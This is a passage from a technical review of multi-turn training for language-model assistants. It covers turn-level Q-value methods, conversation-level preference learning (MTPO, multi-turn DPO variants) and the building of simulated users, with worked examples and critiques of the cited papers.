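The Q-value version had the highest return of any method tested in every negotiation except the one over camping supplies, where several others, including ArCHer, beat it. But myopic training achieved about 60 per cent of the average improvement. The reward arrives only when a deal closes, so myopic training teaches the model to close quickly, which is nearly enough when price is the only issue. Q-values brought larger gains in negotiations over several items or issues, again except for camping supplies. In some of these tasks, the model learned to trade things worth less to it for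 things worth more.

The theorem also depends on accurate Q-values. If the estimates can be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, a policy that appears no worse at any history may lose up to $2\epsilon$ per turn, or $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ over a conversation. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.9, errors of 0.01 could reduce the return by up to 0.2. Large errors are most likely for messages that the deployed model seldom sends. The researchers suggest varying the model's tone, length and style during deployment to collect a wider range of messages, but the predictions would then need a correction because a different policy had produced the conversations.

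Covariate shift also remains. The theorem requires an improvement at every history, but GRPO trains only on histories the previous policy produced. The new policy will reach other histories, and only the next deployment can provide data on them.

The reduction therefore allows a single-turn optimiser, but the reward still has to be estimated from complete conversations, with a new set collected whenever the policy changes.

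### Getting lost in conversation

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much worse finished models do when they receive a task in pieces. In one problem, a boy makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but two melt every 15 minutes. In the conversational version, a language model playing the user reveals at most one of these facts per turn. An assistant that answers before hearing about the melting will say three hours instead of the correct five.

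The researchers tested 15 models on 600 tasks in programming, mathematics and writing, simulating more than 200,000 conversations. Scores were 39 per cent lower on average when the information came over several turns than when the model had the original instruction. GPT-4.1's accuracy on the maths problems fell from 91.7 to 70.7 per cent. Giving all the pieces at once as a bulleted list preserved 95 per cent of the original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

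Across ten runs of each task, the models were much less consistent. The score at the 90th percentile of runs fell by 16 per cent on average, while the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles more than doubled. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting a task over two turns was enough to cause the problem.

Another test, on four of the tasks, repeated the user's earlier information, either on every turn or once at the end:

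| Model | Bulleted list | Spread over turns | Repeated every turn | Repeated at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |

After the final repetition, the model has the same facts in one message as in the bulleted list, yet it scores 14 to 18 points lower, so the earlier conversation must be interfering. Laban and colleagues find that models answer too early and then rely too heavily on their own wrong answers. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the scoring doesn't penalise a failed attempt, because the conversation continues until the model succeeds or the facts run out. A wrong guess lowers the score because it stays in the history and affects later answers.

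Covariate shift would produce this kind of failure in a model that had rarely trained on histories containing its own mistakes. Myopic training would also encourage early answers. But Laban and colleagues compared finished models rather than training methods, so their results can't show that single-turn training is the cause.

Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, attribute early answers partly to training for immediate rewards. They cite *CollabLLM* (2025) by Shirley Wu and co-authors, a method that simulates how a conversation may continue and rewards a message for its effect on the outcome. This simulation takes more computation as conversations get longer. Chen, Wu and Leskovec avoid simulation by using each model as its own teacher.

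Their method first fine-tunes the model on conversations in which the assistant waits or asks for missing facts. The model then holds further conversations, and at the last turn the program computes two sets of token probabilities for the same answer. It computes the student's from the conversation, including the model's own earlier messages, and the teacher's from a bulleted list of the same facts. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached between 92 and 100 per cent of their original single-turn accuracy on maths problems, closing at least three-quarters of the gap.

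The second stage corrects covariate shift, since the final answer follows messages the model has just written. It uses no long-term reward, but the first stage has already taught the model to wait. Waiting is always right on this benchmark because the simulated user eventually supplies every fact and never leaves. If some users leave when the model asks a question, as in the Portland example, fixed examples of waiting can't teach the model how often to ask.

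The result also weakens the argument in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) that larger models alone won't solve the problem and that a change of architecture is necessary. The paper proposes a separate mediator that rewrites users' messages as explicit instructions, but further training of the same model can recover most of the loss, at least for elementary mathematics.

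According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the six tasks with recent models and still found an average drop of 33 per cent, although some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python programming. The improvement from 39 per cent may be smaller than it looks, because The Decoder describes the new comparison as one with the bulleted list, and on that basis the original drop would have been about 36 per cent.

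*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used real patients' questions and follow-ups instead of divided tasks. GPT-5's average score from a judge fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. However, follow-up questions may be harder, and this comparison can't separate that from the effect of the earlier conversation.

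## Learning from preferences between whole conversations

REFUEL and most of the other methods described so far need a number for every finished conversation. The number can come from the price in a negotiation or the answer to a maths problem, but a tutoring session has no obvious equivalent. Developers can instead show a judge two complete conversations with the same opening and ask which is better. The judge's choice is a *conversation-level preference*. It is easy to give but contains little information, since one choice between two ten-turn conversations has to guide changes to twenty assistant messages.

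### Why one message is hard to rate

A rater may be unable to judge a clarifying question without seeing what follows it. Lang and colleagues also give the example of a seller's high opening price, which looks like a mistake on its own but may be part of a good bargaining strategy.

In the Portland example, where 10 per cent of users leave when asked the question, asking is worth more than booking immediately if the assistant then uses the answer, but less if it books Oregon regardless. A rater who sees only the question has to guess which the assistant will do.

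A correct label can also go out of date when the assistant improves. If an assistant ignores users' answers, booking at once is better than asking first. Training a more capable successor on labels collected from that assistant would teach it not to ask, even though it could use the answers.

### A contest between two policies

Lang and colleagues propose *multi-turn preference optimization* (MTPO), which learns from comparisons of finished conversations. A *preference model* $P(\tau \succ \tau')$ gives the probability that a judge prefers conversation $\tau$ to conversation $\tau'$. The model has to be symmetric, so that $P(\tau' \succ \tau) = 1 - P(\tau \succ \tau')$, but it doesn't have to give each conversation a score. Averaging over the conversations that two policies produce gives $P(\pi \succ \pi')$, the probability that the judge prefers the first policy's conversation. The aim is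 to find

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Learning from preferences between whole conversations can be treated as a game between two assistant policies, each of which talks to its own copy of the user, who is still part of the environment. A policy can always achieve a win rate of one half by copying its opponent, so the policy at the Nash equilibrium wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy.

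Even when preferences are circular, some policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy. For example, a judge of lessons might prefer discussions to lectures, activities to discussions, and lectures to activities, each with probability 0.8. A teacher who always uses one style then loses to one of the others 80% of the time, but a teacher who picks among the three with equal probability wins half of the comparisons against each.

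A Bradley-Terry reward model can't represent this judge's preferences, and the scores it learns depend on which lessons the judge compared. If the data contain no comparisons of activities with lectures, the model predicts that the judge prefers activities to lectures 94 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 20 per cent.

MTPO also penalises each player for moving away from the reference policy. The user transition probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel from the divergence between the player's and the reference policy's distributions of conversations, leaving a sum of divergences over the assistant's turns. Lang and colleagues prove that the game with this penalty has exactly one equilibrium.

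### Measuring a message against a rival

To improve single messages, MTPO needs a Q-value. No policy has a reward of its own here, so the Q-value depends on a rival $\pi'$ as well:

$$Q^{\pi,\pi'}(s_k,y_k) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[P(\tau \succ \pi') - \beta \sum_{j=k}^{K} \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})[s_j] \,\Big|\, s_k, y_k\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is the finished conversation, and the sum is the penalty from turn $k$ onwards. The policy $\pi$ continues from the history $s_k$, but the rival begins at the start of the conversation.

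The rival's starting point matters because a history's value should reflect whether reaching that history was a good idea. If a policy played against a copy of itself that started from the same history, it would win half the time, however bad the history was. Every history would then have the same value before the penalty, and training would not discourage the assistant from reaching bad ones.

In the Portland example, suppose the current policy, which is also the reference policy, asks half the time and books Oregon at once half the time. Suppose also that the judge always chooses the conversation with the higher score and splits ties evenly. The policy's conversations score 1 in 35 per cent of cases, 0.9 in 45 per cent and 0 in 20 per cent. A history in which the user has just left has a value of 0.10, because it can at best tie with another failure. A history in which the user has named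 a city has a value of 0.425. Averaging over replies gives a Q-value of about 0.39 for asking and 0.61 for booking at once.

### Self-play

MTPO uses the current policy $\pi_t$ as its own rival. The update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)^{\beta\eta}\; \pi_t(y \mid s)^{1-\beta\eta}\; e^{\eta Q^{\pi_t,\pi_t}(s,y)}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The first two factors blend the reference policy with the current one, and the third raises the probability of messages that tend to lead to winning conversations. In the example, an update with $\eta = 1$ multiplies the odds of booking at once by $e^{0.215}$, or about 1.24.

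The convergence theorem bounds the policy's divergence from the equilibrium policy by a quantity proportional to $1/(t+1)$. The bound holds for the latest policy, so developers don't have to average over the earlier ones. The proof adds up the divergences at individual histories. Update $t$, with the step sizes the theorem uses, removes a fraction $2/(t+2)$ of the total but adds an error proportional to the square of the step size. The remaining term, the current policy's result against itself minus the equilibrium policy's result against it, is never positive.

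The bound is too loose to predict how long training will take. With ten turns, a penalty weight of 0.01 and Q-values no larger than 1, it equals 3.2 million divided by $t+1$. Another result in the same paper shows that the reference policy's divergence from the equilibrium is at most 50, and the theorem's bound doesn't fall below that until about 64,000 updates. The experiments used 50,000 training steps. The theorem also assumes that Q-values are exact and that the probability of each message can be adjusted separately at every history.

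The practical version trains a language model with a policy gradient and a turn-level critic. At each step, the current policy holds two conversations from the same opening, and a preference model fitted in advance compares them. This version omits the term that keeps each policy close to the previous one. In a variant called MTPO-$\tau$, a mixture of the current and reference policies holds the conversations, where $\tau$ is the mixing rate.

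### Winning more often than scoring well

In the Portland example, self-play moves the policy towards booking immediately, even though asking scores higher on average. This happens because MTPO maximises the chance of winning a comparison, and a judge who always picks the higher score counts a narrow win as much as a large one.

Whether this matters depends on how decisive the judge is. Suppose the judge chooses the first conversation with probability $\sigma(c \times \text{difference in score})$, which is the Bradley-Terry model with a scale factor $c$. The table compares conversations where the assistant asks with those where it books at once.

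| Judge | Comparisons that asking wins |
|---|---|
| $c = 1$ | 52.5% |
| $c = 10$ | 45.4% |
| Always picks the higher score | 28.5% |

At $c = 10$, MTPO without a penalty would learn to book at once. A reward model could recover the scores, up to a constant, from the same judge's choices because it is trained on finished conversations. Reinforcement learning would then average those scores over users' replies and correctly favour asking. Dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption lets MTPO handle circular preferences, but it also means MTPO doesn't account for how much better one outcome is than another. If the judge always picks the higher-scoring conversation, the reward model can't recover the size of the differences either.

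### Teachers and students

Lang and colleagues tested MTPO on Education Dialogue, a set of simulated lessons they created for the purpose. A teacher has to explain a topic such as photosynthesis to a student without knowing in advance whether the student prefers, for example, hands-on activities or class discussion. Some students become anxious or rude when the teaching doesn't suit them, while others adapt.

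Google's Gemini Ultra wrote complete conversations from these descriptions. The researchers fine-tuned two smaller models from Google's T5 family on these conversations, one as the teacher and one as the student. They then sampled pairs of conversations between the two models, asked Gemini Ultra which conversation in each pair was better, and fitted a reward model and a preference model to its answers.

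They compared MTPO with two kinds of single-turn training. For the first, the judge saw two possible teacher messages and predicted which would lead to a better lesson. For the second, a simulation continued the lesson after each message, and the judge compared the finished conversations. They also adapted ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to several turns by fitting a reward model to complete conversations. The table gives the share of comparisons that MTPO-$\tau$ won, first as judged by the smaller Flan-T5 XL and then by Gemini Ultra.

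| Opponent of MTPO-$\tau$ | Flan-T5 XL | Gemini Ultra, 770M models | Gemini Ultra, 3B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.907 | 0.914 | 0.959 |
| Single-turn RLHF, predicted sequel | 0.646 | 0.723 | 0.951 |
| Single-turn RLHF, simulated sequel | 0.634 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Multi-turn RLHF | 0.588 | 0.712 | 0.861 |
| MTPO | 0.561 | Not reported | Not reported |

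One of the 3B results contains an error. The paper reports a win rate of 0.951 for MTPO-$\tau$ against single-turn RLHF, but 0.069 for single-turn RLHF against MTPO-$\tau$. These should sum to 1 but sum to 1.02. MTPO-$\tau$ wins at least 93 per cent of the comparisons on either figure, so the conclusion doesn't change.

More surprisingly, simulating the sequel hardly helped. Under the Flan-T5 judge, RLHF with predicted sequels won 51.5 per cent of comparisons against RLHF with simulated ones, about one standard deviation from an even split. If the main weakness of single-turn training were that raters can't see what happens next, the simulated version should have done clearly better.

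Lang and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The labels describe the policy that produced the continuations, so they become inaccurate as training changes that policy. The labels also compare only messages that follow the same history, so they can't show that the teacher should have avoided that history.

The evidence for MTPO is stronger than for multi-turn training in general. Under the Flan-T5 judge, multi-turn RLHF beat the two single-turn RLHF methods with win rates of 0.601 and 0.592, but the standard deviations across pairs of training runs were 0.06 and 0.053. For MTPO-$\tau$, the standard deviations were 0.017 and 0.026. With Gemini Ultra as the judge, multi-turn RLHF won 54.8 per cent of comparisons against single-turn RLHF at the smaller model size and 82 per cent at the larger.

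The results also depend on the judge's criteria. Gemini Ultra produced both the training labels and the final judgements, and the researchers say their goal was to match its preferences. They instructed it to look for clear, enthusiastic teaching and active participation, and to consider more than whether the student understood the topic, but the instructions don't mention accuracy. In one published sample lesson, the teacher wrongly lists "Ottoman Russia" among the Central Powers of the First World War.

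### Selling a car from preferences alone

In Car Dealer, the negotiation task from *LMRL Gym*, the dealer's reward is the sale price, so Lang and colleagues could test how much is lost by replacing prices with preferences. They simulated a judge by generating preferences from the prices with the Bradley-Terry model, so the judge was less likely to choose the conversation with the lower price when the prices were far apart.

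Ordinary reinforcement learning with direct access to the price reached an average reward of 58.4. MTPO reached 57.1 with a fresh preference for each pair of conversations. The researchers conclude that MTPO learns as well as reinforcement learning, but the gap is several times the reported uncertainty of 0.2 to 0.3.

In the second test, the methods learned from a fixed set of recorded preferences. RLHF with a fitted reward model reached 53.2, while MTPO with a fitted preference model reached 58.6. This is unexpected because the Bradley-Terry model was exactly right for these data. The researchers suggest that a preference model may generalise better because it is less tied to the policy that produced its training conversations. It is also unclear why MTPO did better with the fitted preference model than with the true one. Each result averages five training runs.

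### Direct preference optimization over several turns

MTPO needs a critic and new conversations throughout training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids both by training the policy directly on recorded comparisons. Extending DPO to several turns relies on a cancellation of terms that holds when the environment is a tool with predictable output but fails when it is a user.

With the reference penalty, the best policy at each history satisfies

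$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid s_k)} = Q(s_k,y_k) - V(s_k)$$

where the values take future penalties into account. If the only score $u(\tau)$ arrives at the end, the Q-value of the last message is that score. The Q-value of any earlier message is the expected value of the next history. When the transition is deterministic, the next history is certain, so the expectation is simply $V(s_{k+1})$. For three turns, the log-ratios add up to

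$$\big[V(s_2) - V(s_1)\big] + \big[V(s_3) - V(s_2)\big] + \big[u(\tau) - V(s_3)\big] = u(\tau) - V(s_1)$$

The intermediate values cancel, and $V(s_1)$ cancels too when we compare two conversations with the same opening. The difference in score therefore equals the difference between the two sums of log-ratios. Putting this into the Bradley-Terry model gives the multi-turn DPO loss, which Xiong and colleagues call M-DPO:

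$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_k \log \frac{\pi(y_k^w \mid s_k^w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k^w \mid s_k^w)} - \beta \sum_k \log \frac{\pi(y_k^l \mid s_k^l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k^l \mid s_k^l)}\right)$$

The superscripts mark the winning and losing conversations. The paper's formula swaps them, which would train the model towards the losing conversation.

Rafailov and colleagues derive the same cancellation for tokens in *From r to Q*. Within a response, the log-ratio of a token equals the immediate reward plus the value after the token minus the value before it, so it is an advantage. DPO can therefore use labels on whole summaries to learn which words made a summary worse.

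The cancellation also means that the most probable text under an ideally trained model is the one with the highest penalised reward. In a test on 256 summarisation prompts, a search that kept five candidate texts at each step instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15 per cent. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and eventually worse. The same search across several turns of a conversation would also have to choose the user's replies, which the assistant can't do.

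### The residue from a random reply

When a user replies, the Q-value contains the average of the possible next values, but the conversation continues from only one of them. The cancellation therefore leaves a residue at each turn:

$$\delta_k = V(s_{k+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{k+1}) \mid s_k, y_k\big]$$

Suppose the user is equally likely to give either of two replies to a message, and the resulting histories have values 0.9 and 0.1. The expected value is 0.5, so the residue is $+0.4$ after the first reply and $-0.4$ after the second. The assistant wrote the same message in both cases, but the conversation with the better reply is more likely to be labelled as preferred. M-DPO has no term for this difference, so the loss treats it as an effect of the assistant's messages.

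If both conversations in a comparison begin with the same assistant message, its log-ratio is the same in each and cancels, so training attributes the difference between the conversations to later messages. It raises the probability of what the assistant wrote after the user's good reply and lowers the probability of what it wrote after the bad one, even if that was the best possible recovery. When every recorded answer to a bad reply belongs to a losing conversation, training can lower the probability of all those answers and raise that of messages nobody has tested.

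If the conversations begin with different messages, luck can distort the choice between them. DPO treats the log-odds of winning as the difference in Q-values. In the Portland example, asking is worth 0.11 more than booking at once. For a judge with $c = 10$, this should give log-odds of 1.1, so asking should win 75 per cent of comparisons. It actually wins 45.4 per cent, so minimising the loss would favour booking even with unlimited data. With $c = 1$, the expected and actual figures are 52.7 and 52.5 per cent, so the distortion is negligible. The size of the distortion depends on how large the effect of luck is relative to the randomness in the judge's choices.

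The sum of these residues over the turns is the luck term that Xiong and colleagues separate from the rest of a conversation's score. They prove that, with probability at least 0.9, the absolute value of this sum is at most four times the square root of the summed variances of the next-state values. For the single reply above, the bound is 1.6, although the residue is always 0.4 in absolute value. The bound is loose, but it shows that the error comes from randomness in the environment.

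For code execution, the residue is zero if the history determines the output. The researchers tested their approach on mathematics with a code interpreter, labelling conversations by whether the final answer was correct. Starting from fine-tuned models, they repeatedly collected new solutions and trained on them. Google's 7-billion-parameter Gemma-1.1 model improved from 77.5 to 83.9 per cent on the school problems in GSM8K and from 46.1 to 51.2 per cent on the harder MATH set. These gains support the loss where its main assumption is reasonable, but the experiments didn't test it with users.

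### A derivation that hides the residue

A shorter argument gives the same loss, and no residue appears in it. It treats the whole conversation as one response and applies single-turn DPO to it. A conversation's probability includes the probabilities $U$ of the user's replies, but these factors are the same under the trained policy and the reference policy, so they cancel from the ratio.

Xiong and colleagues warn that this argument doesn't always lead to the best policy. The single-turn solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{u/\beta}$, so applying it to whole conversations changes the probabilities of the user's replies too. In the example with values of 0.9 and 0.1 and $\beta = 1$, the good reply would become $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2, times as common as the bad one and appear in 69 per cent of conversations. A policy that sends the same message can't achieve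 this, because the user still gives the good reply half the time. Masking the user's words doesn't help, because their probabilities have already cancelled from the loss.

### Changing the penalty

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach, called DMPO. In single-turn DPO, the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1 depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses share a prompt. Over several turns, each history has its own constant, and two different conversations pass through different histories. The researchers claim that these constants can't cancel. This is too strong, because the values in the deterministic derivation above do cancel from turn to turn.

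DMPO replaces the penalty on the policy with a penalty on its *occupancy measure*. This is written $d^\pi(s,y)$ and gives the discounted share of a policy's turns in which it reaches history $s$ and writes message $y$. Under this penalty, the best occupancy measure has the form

$$d^*(s,y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, d^{\text{ref}}(s,y)\, e^{r(s,y)/\beta}$$

There is now a single $Z$ for all histories. It still wouldn't cancel between conversations of different lengths, because the longer one would include it more times. Shi and colleagues therefore divide each conversation's discounted reward by the sum of its discount factors. The transition probabilities cancel from the ratio of occupancy measures, which leaves the same log-ratios as in M-DPO with a weight on each turn:

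$$\phi(k,K) = \gamma^{k-1}\,\frac{1-\gamma^{K-k+1}}{1-\gamma^{K}}$$

For a four-turn conversation, the weights are:

| Loss | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-DPO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DMPO, $\gamma$ close to 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| DMPO, $\gamma = 0.9$ | 1 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| DMPO, $\gamma = 0.5$ | 1 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

Early messages count more because they affect the probability of every later history. At $\gamma = 0$, only the first message counts, and the loss becomes ordinary single-turn DPO.

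DMPO doesn't remove the residue. Its loss contains only the policy's log-ratios and these fixed weights, so a message contributes the same amount whether a lucky or an unlucky reply follows. Giving later turns less weight redistributes the effect of luck, but the loss has no term that measures luck.

The derivation also has the same problem as the shorter argument for M-DPO. The ideal occupancy measure may require users to give good replies more often than they do. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this optimum may be unattainable, because the environment constrains which histories can follow one another, and they describe DMPO as an approximation. They also say that no loss can rigorously optimise the objective in multi-turn dynamic environments in general. That seems too pessimistic, because REFUEL's squared loss averages over users' replies.

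Dividing by the sum of the discount factors also changes the method's assumption about how judges compare conversations. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 0.9 for booking correctly after one question counts as 0.43, while an immediate correct booking counts as 1. Real judges may not penalise a question that heavily.

Shi and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on simulated shopping, science experiments and household tasks. They used expert action sequences as the winners and a fine-tuned model's own attempts as the losers. When they left repetitive and meaningless attempts in the data, DMPO beat DPO in eight of ten comparisons, mostly by small margins. DPO's performance fell quickly as these attempts became longer, while DMPO's was much more stable.

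After the researchers removed the poor attempts, DMPO scored 0.701 on the shopping task, compared with 0.698 for a method that repeatedly collects new attempts and trains on them with DPO. On science tasks of familiar types, DMPO scored 0.724 and the other method 0.685. These results suggest that the weights help with long, noisy examples. In all three tasks, programs rather than people produce the replies, so the results provide little evidence about how DMPO handles unpredictable users.

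### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

The correction for luck that Xiong and colleagues suggest would enter the loss as a margin that varies between comparisons. In the example, the lucky conversation has a residue of $+0.4$ and the unlucky one $-0.4$. The margin is therefore 0.8, which accounts for the whole expected difference in score, so the loss does not reward or punish the assistant's messages for that difference. The method would then need a critic, and the researchers note that the distinction between direct preference learning and ordinary reinforcement learning becomes less clear.

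Another option is to use different labels. Rafailov and colleagues mention contrastive preference learning, a method by Joey Hejna and co-authors that extends direct preference training to general decision processes. It assumes that people prefer the behaviour with less *regret*, meaning that its actions fall less far short of the best available ones. Such a judge compares the sums of the advantages. Since an advantage already averages over the user's replies, there is no residue to correct. Such judgements are difficult to get, because a person reading two finished conversations may find it hard to ignore how each one ended.

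*DiaTool-DPO* (2025) uses a rule to label conversations by whether the assistant chose the right step, so the labels don't depend on luck in how the user responds, although the paper doesn't present its method as a solution to this problem. It trains assistants to use tools on 16,794 pairs of conversations that start with the same user request but may differ in what the user says later. If the request lacks information that the tool needs, the preferred assistant asks for all of it, while the rejected one guesses or asks for only part of it. If the request is already complete, the preferred assistant calls the tool immediately.

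The loss is based on DMPO and masks the user's words. DMPO's weights add up to a larger total in longer conversations, which matters because the preferred conversation is always the longer one when information is missing and always the shorter one when no suitable tool exists. The loss therefore divides the weights by their total. It also subtracts a margin, but the margin is a fixed constant intended to make training more demanding, so it doesn't correct for luck.

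Learning from the rejected conversations was important. When the researchers continued supervised fine-tuning on the preferred conversations alone, the model got better at asking for missing information, but its score for calling tools fell by 45 per cent. Preference training, even without the special weights and margin, improved asking by a similar amount and avoided that fall. However, the rule always ranks a question above a guess when information is missing, so the assistant can't learn from these labels when a question would drive away so many users that guessing is better.

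## Simulated users as the source of replies

To learn how many users a question drives away, an assistant has to ask it and see how they respond. Nearly all multi-turn training gets those responses from a *user simulator*, a model that writes the user's messages.

Live users are too slow and expensive to supply the replies needed for training. If each update uses 64 opening requests, with eight five-turn conversations for each, it requires 2,560 user messages, and 100 updates require 256,000. An undertrained assistant may also harm the users it talks to. Finally, REFUEL needs two continuations from the same point in a conversation, and a person who has already taken part in one can't reply in the second as if they hadn't.

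Logged conversations are cheaper, but they contain replies only to messages that an assistant sent. If the logged assistant always booked the Oregon flight without asking which Portland the user meant, the logs can't show how many users would have left if asked. Assistants also rarely send the same message twice, so estimating the user transition requires generalising from how users replied to similar messages. NJFun did this by grouping dialogues into 62 states, and a language model can do it from the full text.

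The simulator usually receives a description $z$ of what the user wants, which the assistant can't see, and defines a distribution $\hat U(x_{k+1} \mid z, s_k, y_k)$ over the user's next message. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes $z$ by summarising real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of people's exchanges with OpenAI models. The judges that score the finished conversation also see $z$, so they can check whether the assistant found out what the user wanted.

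### Three ways to build a simulator

The simplest way to simulate a user is to prompt a general model to play one with goal $z$. This requires no human data, but the model's developers trained it to be a helpful and explicit assistant, and its training objective doesn't reward it for resembling a user. Suh and colleagues tested two refinements, starting from a real user's opening message and adding a random trait such as impatience.

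The second way is to fine-tune a model on real users' messages by minimising

$$-\sum_k \log \hat U_\phi(x_{k+1} \mid z, s_k, y_k)$$

over recorded conversations, where $\phi$ stands for the simulator's parameters. The mask now keeps only the user's words. Tarek Naous and co-authors built UserLM-8B this way in 2025. Covariate shift affects such a simulator too, because it learns from real histories but then has to continue its own. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, find that fine-tuned simulators sound natural but often omit part of what the user wanted. Prompted models tend to convey more of it, but in unusually polished messages.

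The third way is reinforcement learning, with the simulator as the policy and a fixed assistant as its environment. The objective is

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{z,\,\tau}\big[R_{\text{sim}}(z,\tau)\big]$$

where $\tau$ is a conversation between the two. The difficulty is choosing $R_{\text{sim}}$, since realism has no known formula.

### Rewards for realism

Gul and colleagues use a *discriminator*, a small classifier that estimates whether a person wrote the user's messages. Their reward is

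$$R_{\text{sim}} = q\,(c + n + e)$$

where $q$ is 0 if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself or slips into the assistant's role, and 1 otherwise. The other terms are the share of the user's requirements that the messages conveyed ($c$), whether the discriminator took the messages for real ones ($n$), and whether the conversation ended at the right point ($e$).

With a fixed discriminator, the simulator maximised $n$ within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages over fewer turns. The discriminator is therefore retrained every 25 steps on the simulator's latest output. The resulting model, UserLM-2.0, met the standards for both task and naturalness in 46.2 per cent of conversations, compared with 14.1 per cent for the strongest earlier simulator. The naturalness standard is lenient, because fooling any one of three detectors is enough, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the best prompted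 model, met it only 10.2 per cent of the time.

A simulator can also write convincing messages and still decide differently from real users. *TRACER* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examines customer-service chats in which a business hopes the customer will leave contact details. About 51 per cent of the real customers left them. When prompted general models played the customer, the figure ranged from 6 to 80 per cent, and for a model fine-tuned on the real chats it was 12 per cent.

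The researchers then added reinforcement learning. Their simulator gives a score for the customer's current intent before each message, and the reward compares these scores with those for the real customer. The last scores should match, and the whole sequence earns

$$R_{\text{traj}} = \eta\,\exp\left[-\alpha\,\frac{D + \beta\,|\hat T - T|}{T}\right]$$

Here $T$ and $\hat T$ are the lengths of the real and simulated conversations, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights, and $\eta$ lowers the reward for scores that hardly change. $D$ is the mismatch that remains after *dynamic time warping*, which stretches one sequence to fit the other. If the real scores are 1, 2, 3 and the simulated ones are 1, 1, 2, 3, then $D$ is zero and only the difference in length lowers the reward.

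With this training, 50.5 per cent of simulated customers left their details, and the simulator matched each customer's decision in 79.2 per cent of cases. People who saw a real and a simulated chat side by side identified the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, compared with over 98 per cent when general models produced the simulated chat. However, another language model estimated the real customers' intent scores from the transcripts. The simulator also trained with only one assistant, which follows a standard procedure, so its reactions to an assistant with new tactics would be an extrapolation.

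*MUSE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts more effort into writing the description $z$. A program writes a profile of a real user, simulates the conversation, compares it with the original and revises the profile. In one original conversation, a lawyer who wants a script for a promotional video doesn't mention a successful case until the last message. The first profile lists the case as background, so a simulator would probably reveal it immediately. The revised profile divides the conversation into five stages and saves the case for the fourth. This reproduces the original more closely, but a simulated user with a set plan may react less to what the assistant says, and the assistant needs those reactions to learn.

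After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on Chinese conversations in six domains, the simulator scored 0.844 out of 1 for whole conversations, compared with 0.781 for GPT-4o and 0.683 before the reinforcement learning. These scores are weak evidence of realism because a language model assigned them, partly for consistency and coherence, which the training reward also measured. Another criterion was how effectively the user pursued a goal, although real users can be ineffective. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a test of tool-using assistants, a language-model judge gave simulated users 0.851 and reference dialogues 0.772. The paper attributes part of this gap to the simulated conversations being longer and warns against concluding that the simulated users were more human.

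*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset in which people reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the assistant's response, information that transcripts lack. The simulator learns to write such private thoughts before each message. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for 13 kinds of realistic behaviour, such as keeping criteria hidden, gradually changing the requirements or failing to answer a clarifying question. The reward depends on whether the behaviour appears at a suitable moment, sounds natural and fits the facts of the case. On a benchmark of agreement with recorded users, the 9-billion-parameter version scored 94.0, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5.

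### Planning with a learned transition model

A model of the user can also help an assistant choose messages during a conversation, without retraining the assistant. SCOPE, a planner by Chen and colleagues that searches over meanings instead of text, learns its transition model from logged conversations. It represents a history $s$ as a list of numbers, $f(s)$, and a candidate message $y$ as the change it makes to that list, $f(s,y) - f(s)$. One model predicts the point the conversation will reach after the user's reply, and another proposes the assistant's later messages. A third scores each point, and the reward for a turn is the change in that score.

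The search starts from the current history and repeatedly follows the message with the highest value of

$$Q(s,y) + \lambda \sqrt{\frac{\log N(s)}{N(s,y)}}$$

where $N(s)$ counts visits to a history and $N(s,y)$ counts how often the search has tried message $y$ there. The second term, with weight $\lambda$, favours messages that the search has seldom tried. After each message, the program samples a reply, continues to a set depth and updates $Q$ with the total reward. When time runs out, the assistant sends the candidate with the highest $Q$.

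With three seconds of planning per turn, SCOPE did better than choosing the message with the best immediate reward. Looking more than four turns ahead brought little further benefit. The tests used two rewards, one for avoiding harmful content and one for the length of the user's replies, which the paper treats as a sign of engagement. Planning for length made the user's replies about 150 tokens longer over five turns. A language model played the user, so although the paper calls the replies human responses, the result doesn't show that people would write more.

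### Optimising for the wrong user

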